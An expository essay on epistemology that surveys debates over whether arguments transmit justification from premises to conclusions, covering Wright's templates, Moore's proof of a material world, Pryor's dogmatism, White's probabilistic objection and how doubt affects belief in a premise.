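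He offers several arguments for treating them differently. One is that people often explain how someone knows a thing by saying that she saw it, but hardly ever by saying only that nobody had drugged her. The coherentist can answer that people don't mention oxygen either. Zangwill replies that an experience counts in favour of knowledge by itself, whereas an absence does not. For example, the number 7 has never taken a hallucinogenic drug, but it knows nothing. This shows that the absence of a drug contributes nothing by itself, but it might still contribute something when someone also has the right experience. If a woman seems to see a theft, learning that nobody drugged her makes it more likely that she knows what happened.

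Another argument is that negative facts cannot produce positive ones. A thing's not being orange, for example, does not make it blue. Zangwill concedes that this is too simple, because people sometimes know negative facts, and a negative fact is then part of what makes their belief knowledge. His better argument is that perception involves a process linking the theft to the woman's belief, whereas no process links her belief to a twin who does not exist. This supports Audi's view that a source does something that a mere safeguard does not, but it will not persuade a coherentist who denies that justification has to come from such a process.

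Zangwill thinks it plausible that the absence of a defeater is *never* part of what makes something knowledge, but he says his paper needs only the weaker claim that this is true of some absences. Extending Audi's distinction to arguments requires more than the weaker claim, because someone still has to show that the absence of doubt about a particular conclusion is one of those absences.

This dispute matters less than it may seem to whether one should doubt a premise. Suppose that having no doubt about the record were part of what justifies Ted's belief about the temperature. A well-founded doubt about the record would then remove part of that justification, whereas on Audi's view it would defeat a justification that came from the phone. Either way, Ted has less reason to believe that it is −30°C. The dispute matters more to whether the premise can support the conclusion. If Ted needed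 justification for the *conclusion* before he could have any for the premise, the argument could not be what first justified the conclusion. But lacking doubt about a claim is not the same as having justification for it, so even a coherentist who is right about defeaters has not shown that Ted needs to justify the conclusion first.

Coherentists who take the comparison with the arch seriously go further and hold that conclusions also support premises. Audi accepts part of this, holding that a person's justification for a claim normally grows with the number of independent, mutually consistent considerations that she believes support it, as when several separate clues suggest that a box of steaks came from the Smiths. Suppose a relative who has kept track of every cold spell in Ted's life tells him that today is his coldest day ever. That testimony would give some independent support to the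 conclusion that today is a record, which might make the reading on his phone more credible. His belief about the temperature would then depend in part positively on the conclusion, and a doubt about the record could both count against that belief and remove the extra support.

Audi denies that coherence could justify beliefs by itself. A man looking at a square field of green grass could believe it is an oval field of brown shrubbery, and that the shrubbery makes him hallucinate green grass. His other beliefs might fit this perfectly. If coherence were all that mattered, it would even be rational for him to let a machine replace his beliefs with the most coherent set possible, whatever his senses told him.

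Audi also explains why supporting beliefs can look more important than they are. To *show* that a belief is justified, a person has to cite other claims that fit with it, and may have to deal with possible defeaters. But a belief can be justified without anyone having shown that it is, just as someone can have a good character without being able to defend it against criticism. If a friend challenges Ted's belief about the temperature by casting doubt on the record, Ted may have to defend the record to defend his belief, but that doesn't mean he believed the phone because of the record.

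### Can dependence be analysed?

The philosopher Tim Oakley raised a more basic problem. He agreed that the dispute between foundationalists and coherentists requires a notion of one belief's justification depending on another's. But he considered several analyses of this notion, rejected them all, and argued that a coherent account is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to give. If he is right, it is unclear what it means to say that a premise does not depend positively on a conclusion.

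The simplest analysis says that a belief depends on whatever it would be unjustified without. This certainly fails, because it leaves out some positive sources of justification. The passenger on the train to Edinburgh gets some of her justification for believing that she is not there yet from the ticket controller, but the station sign would give her enough without him. The analysis also includes too much. The man with the well would have no drinkable water without his neighbours' restraint, so an analysis of this kind treats their restraint in the same way as the rain and fails to explain the difference between negative and positive dependence.

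Zangwill's account of dependence suggests a reply, though he mostly discusses how knowledge and justification depend on things like experiences, and only briefly how they depend on each other. He argues that dependence can't be analyzed in terms of necessary or sufficient conditions. In every possible situation in which someone knows that grass is green, 2 + 2 = 4, but her knowledge about grass doesn't depend on arithmetic. Likewise, Socrates exists if and only if the set whose only member is Socrates exists, but his existence doesn't depend on the set. Zangwill thinks dependence is a basic notion, like identity, which people understand although they can't define it in simpler terms. If he is right, the failure of the analyses doesn't show that the notion is incoherent.

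This reply is reasonable, but it makes the notion only as reliable as people's judgements about particular cases. Those judgements are clear enough for the cabin, the well and the grassy field, but less clear on whether Ted's trust in the reading depends on justification for believing that the app works, or only on his having no reason to think that it doesn't. James Pryor distinguishes several types of dependence partly to deal with such questions. We can assess Ted's own argument without settling this one, since its conclusion is about his past, but we would have to settle it to assess an argument from the reading on his phone to the conclusion that the phone is working.

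## Wright and Davies on premises that presuppose the conclusion

Suppose Ted tries to check his phone's weather app by reasoning that the app shows −30°C, that it is −30°C, and that the app is therefore right this morning. The argument is valid, but it can't help anyone who doubts its conclusion. Ted's only reason for believing that it is −30°C is that the app shows it, and someone who suspects that the app is wrong can't rely on that reason. Crispin Wright and Martin Davies argue that some less obvious arguments have the same defect, including a famous one for the existence of the material world. In these arguments, doubt about the conclusion leads to doubt about a premise, because the evidence for the premise supports it only for someone who already has justification for the conclusion.

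### Toadstool and Twins

Most arguments are not like this. In the Toadstool example from *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle* (Wright 2002), Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. The meal is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal amount of their toxins, which implies that he will soon die.

Suppose Jones's sister doubts this conclusion because he is young and has always been healthy. Her doubt doesn't discredit the evidence, and hearing about the risotto could reasonably change her mind. She would have a better reason for doubt if a doctor examined Jones and expected him to recover. Her credence that he will die might then fall to 0.2. Since she accepts that a lethal dose would kill him, coherence requires her credence that he had one to be at most 0.2 as well. The doctor's opinion outweighs the evidence of the risotto, but the risotto still makes a lethal dose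 more likely than if he had eaten something else.

Doubt has a greater effect in Wright's Twins example, from *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*. Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins whom you know well but have trouble telling apart. A girl who looks just like Jessica walks towards you. You infer that she is Jessica, and therefore not Jocelyn. If you doubt that she is not Jocelyn, you can't go by her looks, because Jocelyn would look the same. If you think Jocelyn is just as likely as Jessica to walk by, your credence that the girl is Jessica should not rise above one half, however long you look. If you already know that Jocelyn is abroad, the girl's looks are excellent evidence that she is Jessica, but you don't need the argument to learn that she isn't Jocelyn.

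The doctor's opinion is a rebutting defeater for the claim that Jones absorbed a lethal dose. In Twins, doubt about whether the girl is Jocelyn instead undercuts the ground for believing that she is Jessica. A person might end up with the same low credence in either premise, but in Twins they also lose their evidence for the premise, so they have nothing left to weigh against their doubt.

With different evidence, Twins becomes a case like Toadstool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which you see the girl's passport, certifying that she is Jessica. You can then accept that she is Jessica without first having a reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn, and learn from the argument that she isn't. Unless you also suspect the twins of swapping passports, the argument could resolve your doubt. The premise and conclusion are the same in both versions, so whether doubting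 the conclusion undermines the ground for the premise depends partly on what that ground is.

### The information-dependence template

Wright expects cases like Twins to be common because evidence seldom supports a claim on its own. When a kettle boils on a camping stove, that is evidence that the liquid inside is close to 100°C if you know that it is water and that you are near sea level. It isn't if you are making tea at Everest base camp. He calls the resulting pattern the information-dependence template. It has two parts:

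1. Some evidence supports a premise only for a person who already has justification for certain background information.
2. The premise, perhaps together with other justified premises, entails part of that information.

When an argument fits the template, you cannot first gain justification for the part of the information that the premise entails by inferring it from the premise, because you need that justification before the evidence can justify the premise. In Twins, the premise is that the girl is Jessica, which entails that she isn't Jocelyn. Her looks support this premise only if you already have independent justification for thinking that she isn't Jocelyn.

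Another of Wright's examples is about football. You see Jones kick a ball between two white posts while his team-mates celebrate, and you infer that he has scored a goal, which entails that a game is taking place. Suppose you also know that there is a film studio nearby, and that the scene is as likely to be part of a film as part of a real game. You no longer have reason to believe that Jones scored. If a bystander tells you that the game is real, you get that reason back, but it would be absurd to treat the goal as further evidence of a game, because you believe that Jones scored only because you took the bystander's word that the game was real.

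An argument can sometimes strengthen a justification that its premise depends on. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part IV*, offers a possible case. Someone tells you that a pen holds fewer than thirty sheep, and you count 28. The sheep keep moving, so you wouldn't have trusted your count by itself, but the count and the testimony support each other. Together they may make you more confident that there are fewer than thirty. Even so, if you came to doubt that there were fewer than thirty, you could no longer trust the count enough to believe that there were 28.

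### The disjunctive template and the fox

The information-dependence template is about premises that people infer from evidence. But we often seem to learn things just by looking. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo sees some zebras in a pen. If they are zebras, they are not mules cleverly disguised to look like zebras. She has done nothing to rule out such a trick, and a glance from the path couldn't rule it out.

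Dretske concluded that closure fails, because the visitor can have justification for believing that the animals are zebras but none for believing that they aren't disguised mules. Wright thinks that closure holds and only transmission fails. If Dretske were right, the visitor could say that she sees that the animals are zebras but isn't entitled to suppose that conditions are suitable for identifying animals by sight. Wright denies that anyone could clear-headedly claim this. If he is right, she can't keep believing that the animals are zebras on the basis of a glance while doubting that they are undisguised.

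To cover such cases, Wright proposed what he calls the disjunctive template. In its original form, the justification for a claim A does not transmit to a claim B if there is some third claim C such that:

- A entails B;
- the person's justification for A is a state that she could not tell apart from one in which C was true;
- C is incompatible with A;
- C would be true if B were false.

In the zoo example, A is that the animals are zebras, B is that they are not disguised mules, and C is that they only look like zebras. The visitor can't tell from her experience whether A or C is true, so she needs some right to set C aside. C would be true if the animals were disguised mules, so setting C aside includes setting aside that possibility. If she needs this right before she can accept A, she can't get it by inferring B from A.

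Brian McLaughlin objected that this template excludes far too much. Almost all our justification is fallible, meaning we could have it even if the claim it supports were false. For any fallible justification, C can be the claim that A is false, and the conditions then hold whatever B is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an example from Jessica Brown. Someone sees a fox in the garbage and infers that the animal is not a cat. Let C be that the animal is not a fox. Her experience is fallible, so she could have had it even if C were true. C is incompatible with the animal's being a fox, and C would be true if the animal were a cat. The template therefore implies that seeing a fox can't justify her in concluding that the animal isn't a cat. Yet looking is a good way to find out, even for someone who expected a cat.

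Wright repaired the third condition. He first required C to be incompatible with the reliable working of the abilities the person is using, and later required it to be incompatible with some presupposition of her inquiry. "The animal is not a fox" no longer qualifies, because her eyes and the light could be good even if the animal were not a fox. A cat disguised as a fox would be incompatible with her being able to identify the animal by looking, but then the fourth condition fails, because if the animal in the garbage were a cat, it would almost certainly be an ordinary cat that looked like one.

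### What an inquiry presupposes

Wright defines a condition as a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it beforehand would rationally commit a person to doubting the inquiry's competence or significance, *whatever its result*. Examples include working eyes, reliable instruments and sound principles of inference. In 2012 he called these conditions "authenticity-conditions", because he thought it an open question whether people really presuppose them.

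The words "whatever its result" exclude ordinary disagreement with a finding. Jones's sister, who doubts that he will die, might distrust a blood test that found a lethal dose, but she would have no complaint if the same test found nothing. Because her doubt would lead her to distrust only one of the results, Jones's death isn't a presupposition of testing his blood. Someone who doubts that the laboratory tested the right sample, however, has reason to distrust either result.

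The disguised mules fit the definition less neatly, since a visitor who suspected that the pen held disguised mules might still trust her eyes if she saw a lion. Wright adds that if a claim conflicts with a presupposition, the denial of that claim is a presupposition too. The visitor's inquiry presupposes that she can identify the animals in the pen by looking. She couldn't do that if they were disguised mules, so her inquiry also presupposes that they aren't.

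Wright proposes that an inquiry cannot justify its own presuppositions merely because its results entail them. He gives the example of someone who measures the sides of a garden water tank to work out how much it holds. She relies on a steady hand, an accurate tape that doesn't stretch and a tank with regular sides. Her measurements can undermine her confidence in these, for instance if she keeps getting different lengths for the same edge. They can also support one of them. If opposite edges match, she has evidence that the tank is regular, but only if the tape has kept its length. If she repeats a measurement to check the tape, she relies on the edge not changing. At each stage she has to trust something else, and it would be irrational to trust her results more than she trusts that.

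For this reason, the proposal applies only to presuppositions that the inquiry could give her no new reason to believe. Background information can also affect whether the inquiry gives her such a reason. Suppose the zoo's owner is so fond of horses and their relatives that he would never let anyone disguise one, though the keepers have disguised other animals. The fact that an animal looks just like a zebra is then good evidence that it is not a disguised mule.

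### Moore's hand

G. E. Moore holds up a hand, says "Here is a hand", and concludes that there is a material world, since any hand is a material object in space. The argument is valid, and Moore points out that a proof has to start somewhere, so he can't be expected to prove every premise. Most people are also surer that they have hands than they are of any philosophical argument that they don't. Wright grants all this but thinks that Moore has still not proved anything to a sceptic.

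His diagnosis starts by adding Moore's evidence:

- I am having an experience exactly like that of seeing my own raised hand.
- Here is a hand.
- Therefore, there is a material world.

On Wright's account, the experience supports the claim about the hand only for someone who is already justified in believing that there is a material world and that experience mostly reveals it, so the argument fits the information-dependence template. Moore is like the person near the film studio. He would need either separate information that such experiences are unlikely unless there is a material world or, as Wright jokes, testimony from a friendly demon. He can't take either for granted in an argument with a sceptic.

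If Moore simply sees his hand and doesn't infer that it is there, Wright argues, the disjunctive template applies. Moore might be unable to tell seeing a hand from having a delusion of one, and if there were no material world, he would have to be deluded. Using one's eyes to find out what is nearby also presupposes a material world, so someone who doubts that there is one has reason to distrust her eyes, whether she seems to see a hand or an empty table. If Wright is right, doubt about the conclusion undermines the only ground Moore has offered for his premise. James Pryor disagrees, holding that Moore only needs to have no reason to doubt the conclusion.

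Wright's diagnosis creates a problem of its own, which he sets out as a sceptical argument:

1. Our beliefs about particular material things rest on the evidence of our senses.
2. That evidence has force only if we have independent justification for believing that there is a material world.
3. So we can't justify that belief by collecting sensory evidence about particular things.
4. Nothing else could justify it.
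5. It needs justification, because it could be false.

It would follow that everything we believe about the material world rests on an assumption we have no justification for. Similar arguments threaten our beliefs about other minds and the past. A line of fresh seaweed far up a beach is evidence that the tide was there some hours ago, but apparently only for someone already entitled to dismiss the idea that the world began ten seconds ago with the seaweed already in place. Football games don't raise this worry, because the fourth step fails when people can ask a bystander.

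### Entitlement and Coliva's alternative

Wright rejects the fourth step for the material world as well. He thinks people have a kind of justification for certain presuppositions that does not come from gathering evidence, which he calls entitlement. He develops the idea in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004) and applies it to "cornerstones". A cornerstone is a claim that a person must have independent justification for before she can have justification for any belief in a whole area, such as the things she can perceive.

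People are granted this right because they could not inquire into anything without it. You could have your eyes tested, but you would have to trust the optician's eyes, or your own when you read the report. An entitlement can be defeated, so you lose the right to trust your eyes if you learn that someone has drugged you. But you don't have to rule out every such possibility before trusting them. Wright compares entitlements to moral rights, which people can have without knowing it. A child who has never wondered whether her eyes work can therefore learn by looking that there is a dog in the garden. But an adult who *claims* to know this can't also say that she has no view on whether her eyes are working.

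Entitlement explains how belief in a material world could be justified before there is any sensory evidence for it. It doesn't make Moore's argument useful to someone who doubts the conclusion, since she would still have to stop doubting before she could rely on her experience. Entitlement also may not oblige her to stop. Wright says that evidence creates obligations about what to believe, whereas entitlements are more like rights, and a person who doesn't exercise a right need not be doing anything wrong.

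Critics have objected that entitlements resemble Pascal's wager, which gives someone a practical reason to believe in God but no evidence that God exists. Wright answers that trusting a presupposition can serve goals such as truth and understanding, so the reason for trusting it is epistemic. He adds that inquiry is impossible without some trust. Michael Williams worries that the same reasoning might entitle people to believe in gods or fairies. Wright replies that Williams's own theory must exclude such beliefs too. This is fair, but it does not show how either theory can exclude them. *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) refines the account and discusses further objections.

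Annalisa Coliva, who calls her position moderate, thinks Wright asks for too much. She argues that cornerstones can't have justification and don't need it. To get justification from experience, a person only has to *assume* that there is a material world. On Coliva's revised version of the information-dependence template, justification does not transmit to a conclusion that a person has to assume in order to have justification for the premise, whether or not the assumption is itself justified. Moore's argument also fails by this standard.

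Coliva and Wright may therefore differ little about what doubt does to Moore's premise. Someone who seriously doubts whether there is a material world has presumably stopped taking it for granted, and both agree that she then can't use her experience as evidence of a hand. They disagree about whether what she has given up had justification. Wright doubts that a mere assumption could be enough, because results that rest on an arbitrary assumption seem only conditionally credible. He interprets Coliva as answering that this assumption isn't arbitrary, since making it is part of what rational inquiry is, much as using 64 squares is part of chess. He objects that nobody is deeply puzzled about why chess has 64 squares, whereas the sceptic's challenge does seem to make sense.

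### Davies on doubt and the purposes of arguing

Davies makes doubt central to his account. He proposed two limitation principles, which identify arguments that cannot transmit justification. Wright thinks one of them rules out the same arguments as the information-dependence template and may just be another way of stating it. The Second Limitation Principle concerns whether someone can think a premise at all. It applies when a person could not rationally doubt the conclusion while accepting both that she can think the premise and that the other premises are justified.

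Davies had in mind an argument discussed by Michael McKinsey:

- I believe that water is wet.
- If I believe that water is wet, my community has encountered water.
- Therefore, my community has encountered water.

The second premise comes from externalism, the theory that what people can think depends partly on their surroundings. On a strong version, nobody could have the concept of water if all apparent contact with water were a hallucination. It would be very odd if a person could learn her community's history just by combining this theory with knowledge of her own thoughts. Davies's principle explains why she can't. If she accepts the theory but doubts that her community has encountered water, she must also doubt that there is any such thought as "water is wet" for her to believe, so her doubt threatens more than her evidence for the first premise.

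Wright objects that the principle is too strict because it takes no account of the grounds for the premises and conclusion, only their content. He imagines a woman who rejects externalism and, after a brain injury, no longer remembers whether anyone in her community has encountered water. She surveys many other societies and finds that every one with the concept of water has encountered water. She concludes that the same is probably true of her own. Her argument supports this reasonable prediction, although it has the same premises and conclusion as McKinsey's. Her survey plays the same role as the passport in Twins.

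Davies later distinguished between using an argument to decide what to believe and using one to settle a question. The purpose affects what the arguer may take for granted. Someone deciding what to believe about the animals at the zoo can rely on her ordinary assumptions, including that zoos don't disguise mules. But if the question is whether *this* zoo has disguised its mules, she can't use that assumption to settle it. She needs to examine the animals more closely or find other evidence.

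Wright had linked transmission to overcoming doubt, but in 2012 he rejected this as a definition, and several critics separate the two altogether. His reason was that someone who doubts a conclusion strongly enough may reasonably question the grounds for the premises, so almost any argument could fail to overcome the doubt. If Jones's sister were nearly certain that he would live, she might wonder whether the mushrooms in the risotto were poisonous. Wright suggests asking instead whether the argument could persuade someone with an open mind. A person with no settled view about Jones's future has good reason to expect his death once she hears about the risotto. But if she has no settled view on whether the girl is Jocelyn, seeing a face that both twins share gives her no reason to believe that the girl is Jessica.

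## Pryor's reply and the force of unreasonable doubt

Pryor (2004), in *What's wrong with Moore's argument?*, agrees with Wright that someone who doubts whether there is a material world can't treat her experience as evidence of a hand. But he thinks people without this doubt don't need prior justification for believing in a material world. In his view, seeming to see a hand is enough to justify believing that a hand is there, provided the person has no reason to suspect that something is wrong. He calls this view dogmatism about perception.

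Pryor traces this support to what perception is like. Seeing a hand, unlike picturing one, feels like finding out that it is there. The support covers only what an experience presents in this way. Someone who sees a man in a blue uniform may immediately think that the police have arrived, but she is justified only if she also has reason to believe that men in blue uniforms are likely to be police officers.

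If dogmatism is true, Moore can look at his hand, conclude that there is a material world, and have more justification for that conclusion than he had before. Pryor then has to explain why the argument seems so feeble. He says that it can't persuade doubters, and that people mistake this for a flaw in how the premise supports the conclusion.

### Five kinds of dependence

People often complain that Moore's premise already "presupposes" or "depends on" his conclusion. Pryor distinguishes five things they might mean:

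1. The premise can't be true unless the conclusion is true.
2. You can't have justification for the premise unless the conclusion is true.
3. You can't have justification for the premise unless you also have justification for the conclusion.
4. Evidence against the conclusion would undermine the kind of justification you have for the premise.
5. Having justification for the conclusion is part of what gives you justification for the premise, so you need it first.

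Every valid argument with one premise has type 1 dependence, so this type of dependence can't be a fault. Some good arguments have type 2. From "I am conscious", a woman can conclude that there is at least one conscious being. If that conclusion were false, nobody could have justification for the premise, but the argument is still good. Type 3 is common where the conclusion is very obvious. Anyone who understands "the wall is red" well enough to be justified in believing it also has justification for believing that the wall is coloured.

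Type 5 does spoil an argument. Suppose you have parked in space 15 and intend to walk there after class and drive home. You infer that you will drive home, and therefore that your car will still be in space 15 when you arrive. Your intention doesn't justify you in believing that you will drive home unless you already have reason to think that nobody has stolen the car or towed it away, so you can't get that reason from the argument. Pryor and Wright agree about this.

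Moore's argument clearly has dependence of type 4, since any evidence that there is no material world would weaken the support that his experience gives to "Here is a hand". The definition mentions the *kind* of justification because, as with the passport in Twins, the ground for the premise matters. Suppose you argue from what you did over the past few days to the conclusion that you haven't taken a memory-altering drug. Evidence that you did take one undermines your premises if you rely on your own memory of those days, but not if you rely on what other people tell you.

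Type 5 is roughly what Audi calls positive dependence, and type 4 is a form of negative dependence. Getting from type 4 to type 5 requires the further principle that if evidence for some hypothesis would undermine your justification, you need prior justification for rejecting that hypothesis. Pryor calls people who accept this principle for a given hypothesis "conservative" about it. A "liberal" about the hypothesis thinks you only need to have no reason to believe it. Wright accepts the conservative label for his own diagnosis of Moore's argument. A person can be conservative about some hypotheses and liberal about others. Pryor, for example, is conservative about whether the car is still in its space.

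Pryor's main example of type 4 without type 5 is about sensations. People who brace themselves for something cold sometimes believe they feel cold when they feel heat. Evidence that you are making this mistake would weaken your justification for believing that you feel cold. But it seems that someone can be justified in believing she feels cold long before she is sophisticated enough to have any view about such mistakes. She could later reason that she feels cold, that she judges that she feels cold, and that she is therefore not making the mistake. Pryor finds nothing wrong with this reasoning.

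A conservative can reply that she was entitled all along, in Wright's sense, to rule out the mistake. So the example doesn't refute conservatism, but it does show that conservatism needs an argument of its own. Although evidence against a conclusion would damage the ground for a premise, it doesn't follow that anyone needed justification for the conclusion first.

### When the conclusion has never come up

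Pryor and Wright mostly agree about who has justification in particular cases. Suppose a girl sees her hand and has never considered whether there is a material world. Both would accept that she is justified in believing she has a hand. They disagree about whether she also needs an entitlement to believe in a material world.

The difference matters when she first draws the conclusion. Suppose she reflects that hands are material objects and infers that there is a material world. On Pryor's view, seeing her hand gives her some justification for this conclusion, while on Wright's view it adds no justification. Neither view gives her a reason to doubt that she has a hand.

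Pryor says less about someone who has considered the conclusion and withholds judgment. He thinks that in some cases she could reasonably accept Moore's reasoning. She would then have to stop withholding judgment, because it would be irrational to rely on her experience of a hand while remaining undecided about whether it was a real perception. In other cases, he thinks, withholding judgment blocks the argument much as disbelief does, though less strongly. He leaves the defence of this distinction to other work. This is a significant gap, because many sceptics claim only that they can't tell whether there is a material world.

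### White's objection from probability

In 2006 Roger White raised an objection that supports Wright's claim that the experience adds nothing. Valaris discusses it in detail in *Dogmatism and Moorean Reasoning*. In one of Pryor's own examples, you see a red wall and infer that it isn't a white wall under deceptive red lights. Pryor believes that seeing the wall makes this conclusion more credible. But if the wall were white and the lights were on, it would look red, and a hypothesis that predicts an experience can't become less probable when the experience occurs.

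Let R be the claim that the wall is red, T the claim that it is a white wall under trick lighting, and L the claim that it looks red. Before looking, you give R a credence of 0.3 and T a credence of 0.1. The remaining 0.6 goes to the possibility that the wall doesn't look red at all. The wall is certain to look red if either R or T is true, so:

P(L) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

P(R|L) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

P(T|L) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

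Looking at the wall raises your credence that it is red from 0.3 to 0.75, but lowers your credence that there is no trick from 0.9 to 0.75. The drop doesn't depend on these particular numbers. T, the hypothesis that there is a trick, becomes more probable whenever it guarantees that the wall will look red, you weren't already certain that the wall would look red, and you gave T some credence to begin with.

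Pryor describes the same pattern in a case about a pet. You are 80% confident that Clio's pet is a dog, and then you learn that it has no hair. It is now more likely to be an American Hairless Terrier but less likely to be a dog, because it could well be a fish or a bird. Pryor thought that Moore's situation was different, since Moore doesn't discover his hands in a surprising way that makes a material world less likely. White's result implies that the wall case, at least, is like the pet case. The result applies less directly to Moore's conclusion, because "there is no material world" doesn't by itself predict that anyone will seem to see a hand, whereas a more specific hypothesis does, such as that Moore is a brain in a vat receiving signals that make him seem to see one.

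White also derived a limit on your credence in the premise. A red wall can't be a white wall under trick lighting, so after looking, your credence that the wall is red can't exceed your credence that there is no trick. Looking can't raise the latter, so your credence that the wall is red can't exceed your credence before looking that there was no trick. If you had thought a trick as likely as not, you couldn't be more than 50% confident that the wall is red, however red it looked. White takes this to suggest that you can't use the premise to justify the conclusion, because you must already be fairly confident of the conclusion before you can rely on the premise.

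Valaris replies that the limit concerns how confident you have to be, not what justifies your confidence. A dogmatist can accept that worrying about trick lighting prevents someone from trusting her eyes, but denies that a person who isn't worried needs independent justification for not worrying. This seems right. The calculation shows that doubt about the conclusion restricts belief in the premise, which Pryor and Wright already agreed on. It doesn't show that the premise's justification depends on the conclusion.

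The reply doesn't rescue Pryor's further claim that seeing the wall makes the conclusion more credible. A dogmatist could defend that claim by arguing that the evidence includes more than the experience. In an example from Valaris, Mary infers from past winters that it will be cold in Moscow next January. The past winters don't rule out a demon who has waited until now to make January warm. But if Mary *knows* that next January will be cold, that fact is now part of her evidence and rules out the demon. Valaris points out that forbidding her to use it comes close to assuming that she must rule out the demon independently, which dogmatists deny. This defence works only if there are strict limits on what counts as evidence. Without them, someone who is 75% confident that the wall is red could take its redness as given and become certain that there is no trick.

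A dogmatist might instead reject the rules of probability that White relies on. Pryor mentions a non-classical theory of probability that he needs for his view of withholding judgment and for his full answer to another critic, Stewart Cohen. One reason to want such a theory is that the standard rules require a person's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, which makes it hard to represent someone who has never considered whether the lights are deceptive. But if the only benefit is that looking at the wall counts against trick lighting, that is a weak reason to give up the standard rules.

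Dogmatists may not need to defend that claim. Wright (2012) says in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* that many philosophers think dogmatism depends on whether Moore's proof transmits justification. Valaris argues that dogmatism, properly understood, implies that reasoning like Moore's is defective, though he leaves open whether the defect prevents it from justifying anything or only makes it unpersuasive.

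### Persuading a doubter

Pryor objects that Wright's 2002 definition of a cogent argument equates overcoming doubt with reaching a reasonable conviction. A person who had no doubts can reach a reasonable conviction by following an argument that would be useless to a doubter.

Beebee (2000), in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, makes a similar criticism of Davies with an example about Australian football. A reader sees a newspaper report that the Crows won the Grand Final and infers that they won. One of her friends, who missed the match, doubts it because North Melbourne are a much better team. The report can change his mind, because his reason for doubt has nothing to do with newspapers. Another friend doubts it because she doubts that anything exists outside her own mind. She will also doubt that the newspaper exists, so the argument can't persuade her.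 But nobody would infer from this that people can't learn football results from newspapers.

The two friends doubt the same conclusion, but only one has a reason to doubt the premise. Beebee concludes that an argument begs the question only against people whose reasons for doubting the conclusion also discredit the evidence for a premise. The philosopher Frank Jackson had proposed that an argument begs the question if *any* sane person who doubted the conclusion would reject that evidence. The football argument doesn't beg the question by Jackson's standard, which is the right result for most readers but doesn't explain why the argument fails with the sceptic.

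Wright can answer that some arguments can't persuade anyone who doubts their conclusions. Anyone who seriously doubts that the girl in Twins is not Jocelyn has to stop relying on her looks, whatever prompted the doubt. So Beebee's example shows that an argument can transmit justification even if it fails to persuade a particular doubter, but it leaves open whether an argument can do so if it can't persuade any doubter.

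Beebee also explains why seeing a hand might seem to add nothing to a person's justification for believing in a material world, even if nothing prevents transmission. People may already have as much justification for that belief as they can get. A 49-year-old has no more reason to believe in a material world than a 31-year-old, despite 18 more years of looking at things. Similarly, another proof of a simple logical law adds no justification for a logician who is already certain of it, but it could justify the law to a first-year student. This explanation is plausible for the material world but doesn't work for Twins, where someone with very little justification for believing that the girl isn't Jocelyn still gains none by looking at her. Twins is better explained as dependence of type 5.

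Tucker (2010), in *When Transmission Fails*, defines transmission solely by whether a person's belief in the conclusion is justified because she bases it on a justified belief in a premise. The definition doesn't mention doubt. Tucker argues that competent deductions fail this test only when they are circular. He thinks inferences like Moore's can avoid circularity or be circular only in a harmless way, though this depends partly on how perception justifies beliefs.

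An argument might even resolve a doubt without transmitting justification. Doulas cites Ram Neta as arguing that Moore's proof can rationally remove doubt even if it fails to transmit. The issue is hard to settle partly because "transmission" is ambiguous. Wright lists six ideas people might mean by the term, most of which aren't equivalent. What a doubter should do about a premise depends less on whether the argument transmits justification than on whether the reason for the doubt also counts against the evidence for the premise.

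### Doubt held for no good reason

Everyone in this debate accepts that good evidence against Moore's conclusion would undermine his premise. But people also doubt things for bad reasons or no reason. Plantinga holds that even an unreasonable belief can defeat a reasonable one. Pryor denies that an unreasonable doubt removes any justification, but he thinks it still has an effect.

Pryor distinguishes having justification for a belief from holding a belief that is justified. Suppose you believe, without evidence, that your colour vision is defective, and then you see a red wall. According to Pryor, the wall's looking red still gives you justification for believing that it is red, because you have no reason to distrust your eyes. But if you did believe that it was red because it looked red, your belief would be irrational, and therefore not justified, since you also believe that you can't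 tell colours by looking. So you have justification that you can't reasonably use until you stop doubting your eyes.

Pryor calls this rational obstruction. To test whether a doubt obstructs a belief, you imagine that the doubt is well supported and ask whether it would then undermine your ground for the belief. If it would, then having the doubt makes it irrational to hold the belief on that ground, whether or not anything supports the doubt. The same method gives a notion of rational commitment. If you believe for no reason that Johnny can fly, you are committed to believing that someone can fly. It doesn't follow that you *should* believe this, since you may have excellent evidence that nobody can fly. Your commitment lasts only as long as you keep the belief about Johnny.

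The method also explains how a baseless doubt about Moore's conclusion affects belief in his premise. Good evidence against a material world would undermine the support that experience gives to "Here is a hand". A baseless doubt therefore makes it irrational to believe in the hand because of that experience, though the experience still justifies the claim. Pryor compares this to a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. Someone with groundless doubts about the axioms can't reasonably accept the theorem because of the proof, but the doubts are at fault, not the proof. The philosopher Michael Bergmann also thinks that doubting Moore's conclusion prevents a person from justifiably believing his premise.

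In Pryor's terms, Ted's vague feeling that nothing record-breaking could happen to him rationally *opposes* believing both of his premises together. It doesn't obstruct his reliance on the phone, because even a well-founded doubt about the record needn't discredit the phone.

A doubt may matter less when the person who has it knows it is groundless but can't get rid of it. Pryor calls such doubts pathological and suggests that they may not obstruct anything. Someone might be unable to shake the belief that she is a brain in a vat, yet recognise that it is unjustified and go on trusting her eyes. She would be irrational in one respect, but her beliefs about what she sees might still be well founded.

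People can also consider a doubt without having it, as most readers of Descartes's *Meditations* do. Pryor thinks that considering a doubt has no effect by itself. But a clever sceptic may persuade someone that her experience gives her no justification. If the argument convinces her, her justification may really be weakened, and even a mistaken belief that she has none could obstruct her from relying on her eyes. On this account, scepticism is an illness that some people catch from sceptical arguments rather than a truth about everyone, and the cure is to see what is wrong with those arguments.

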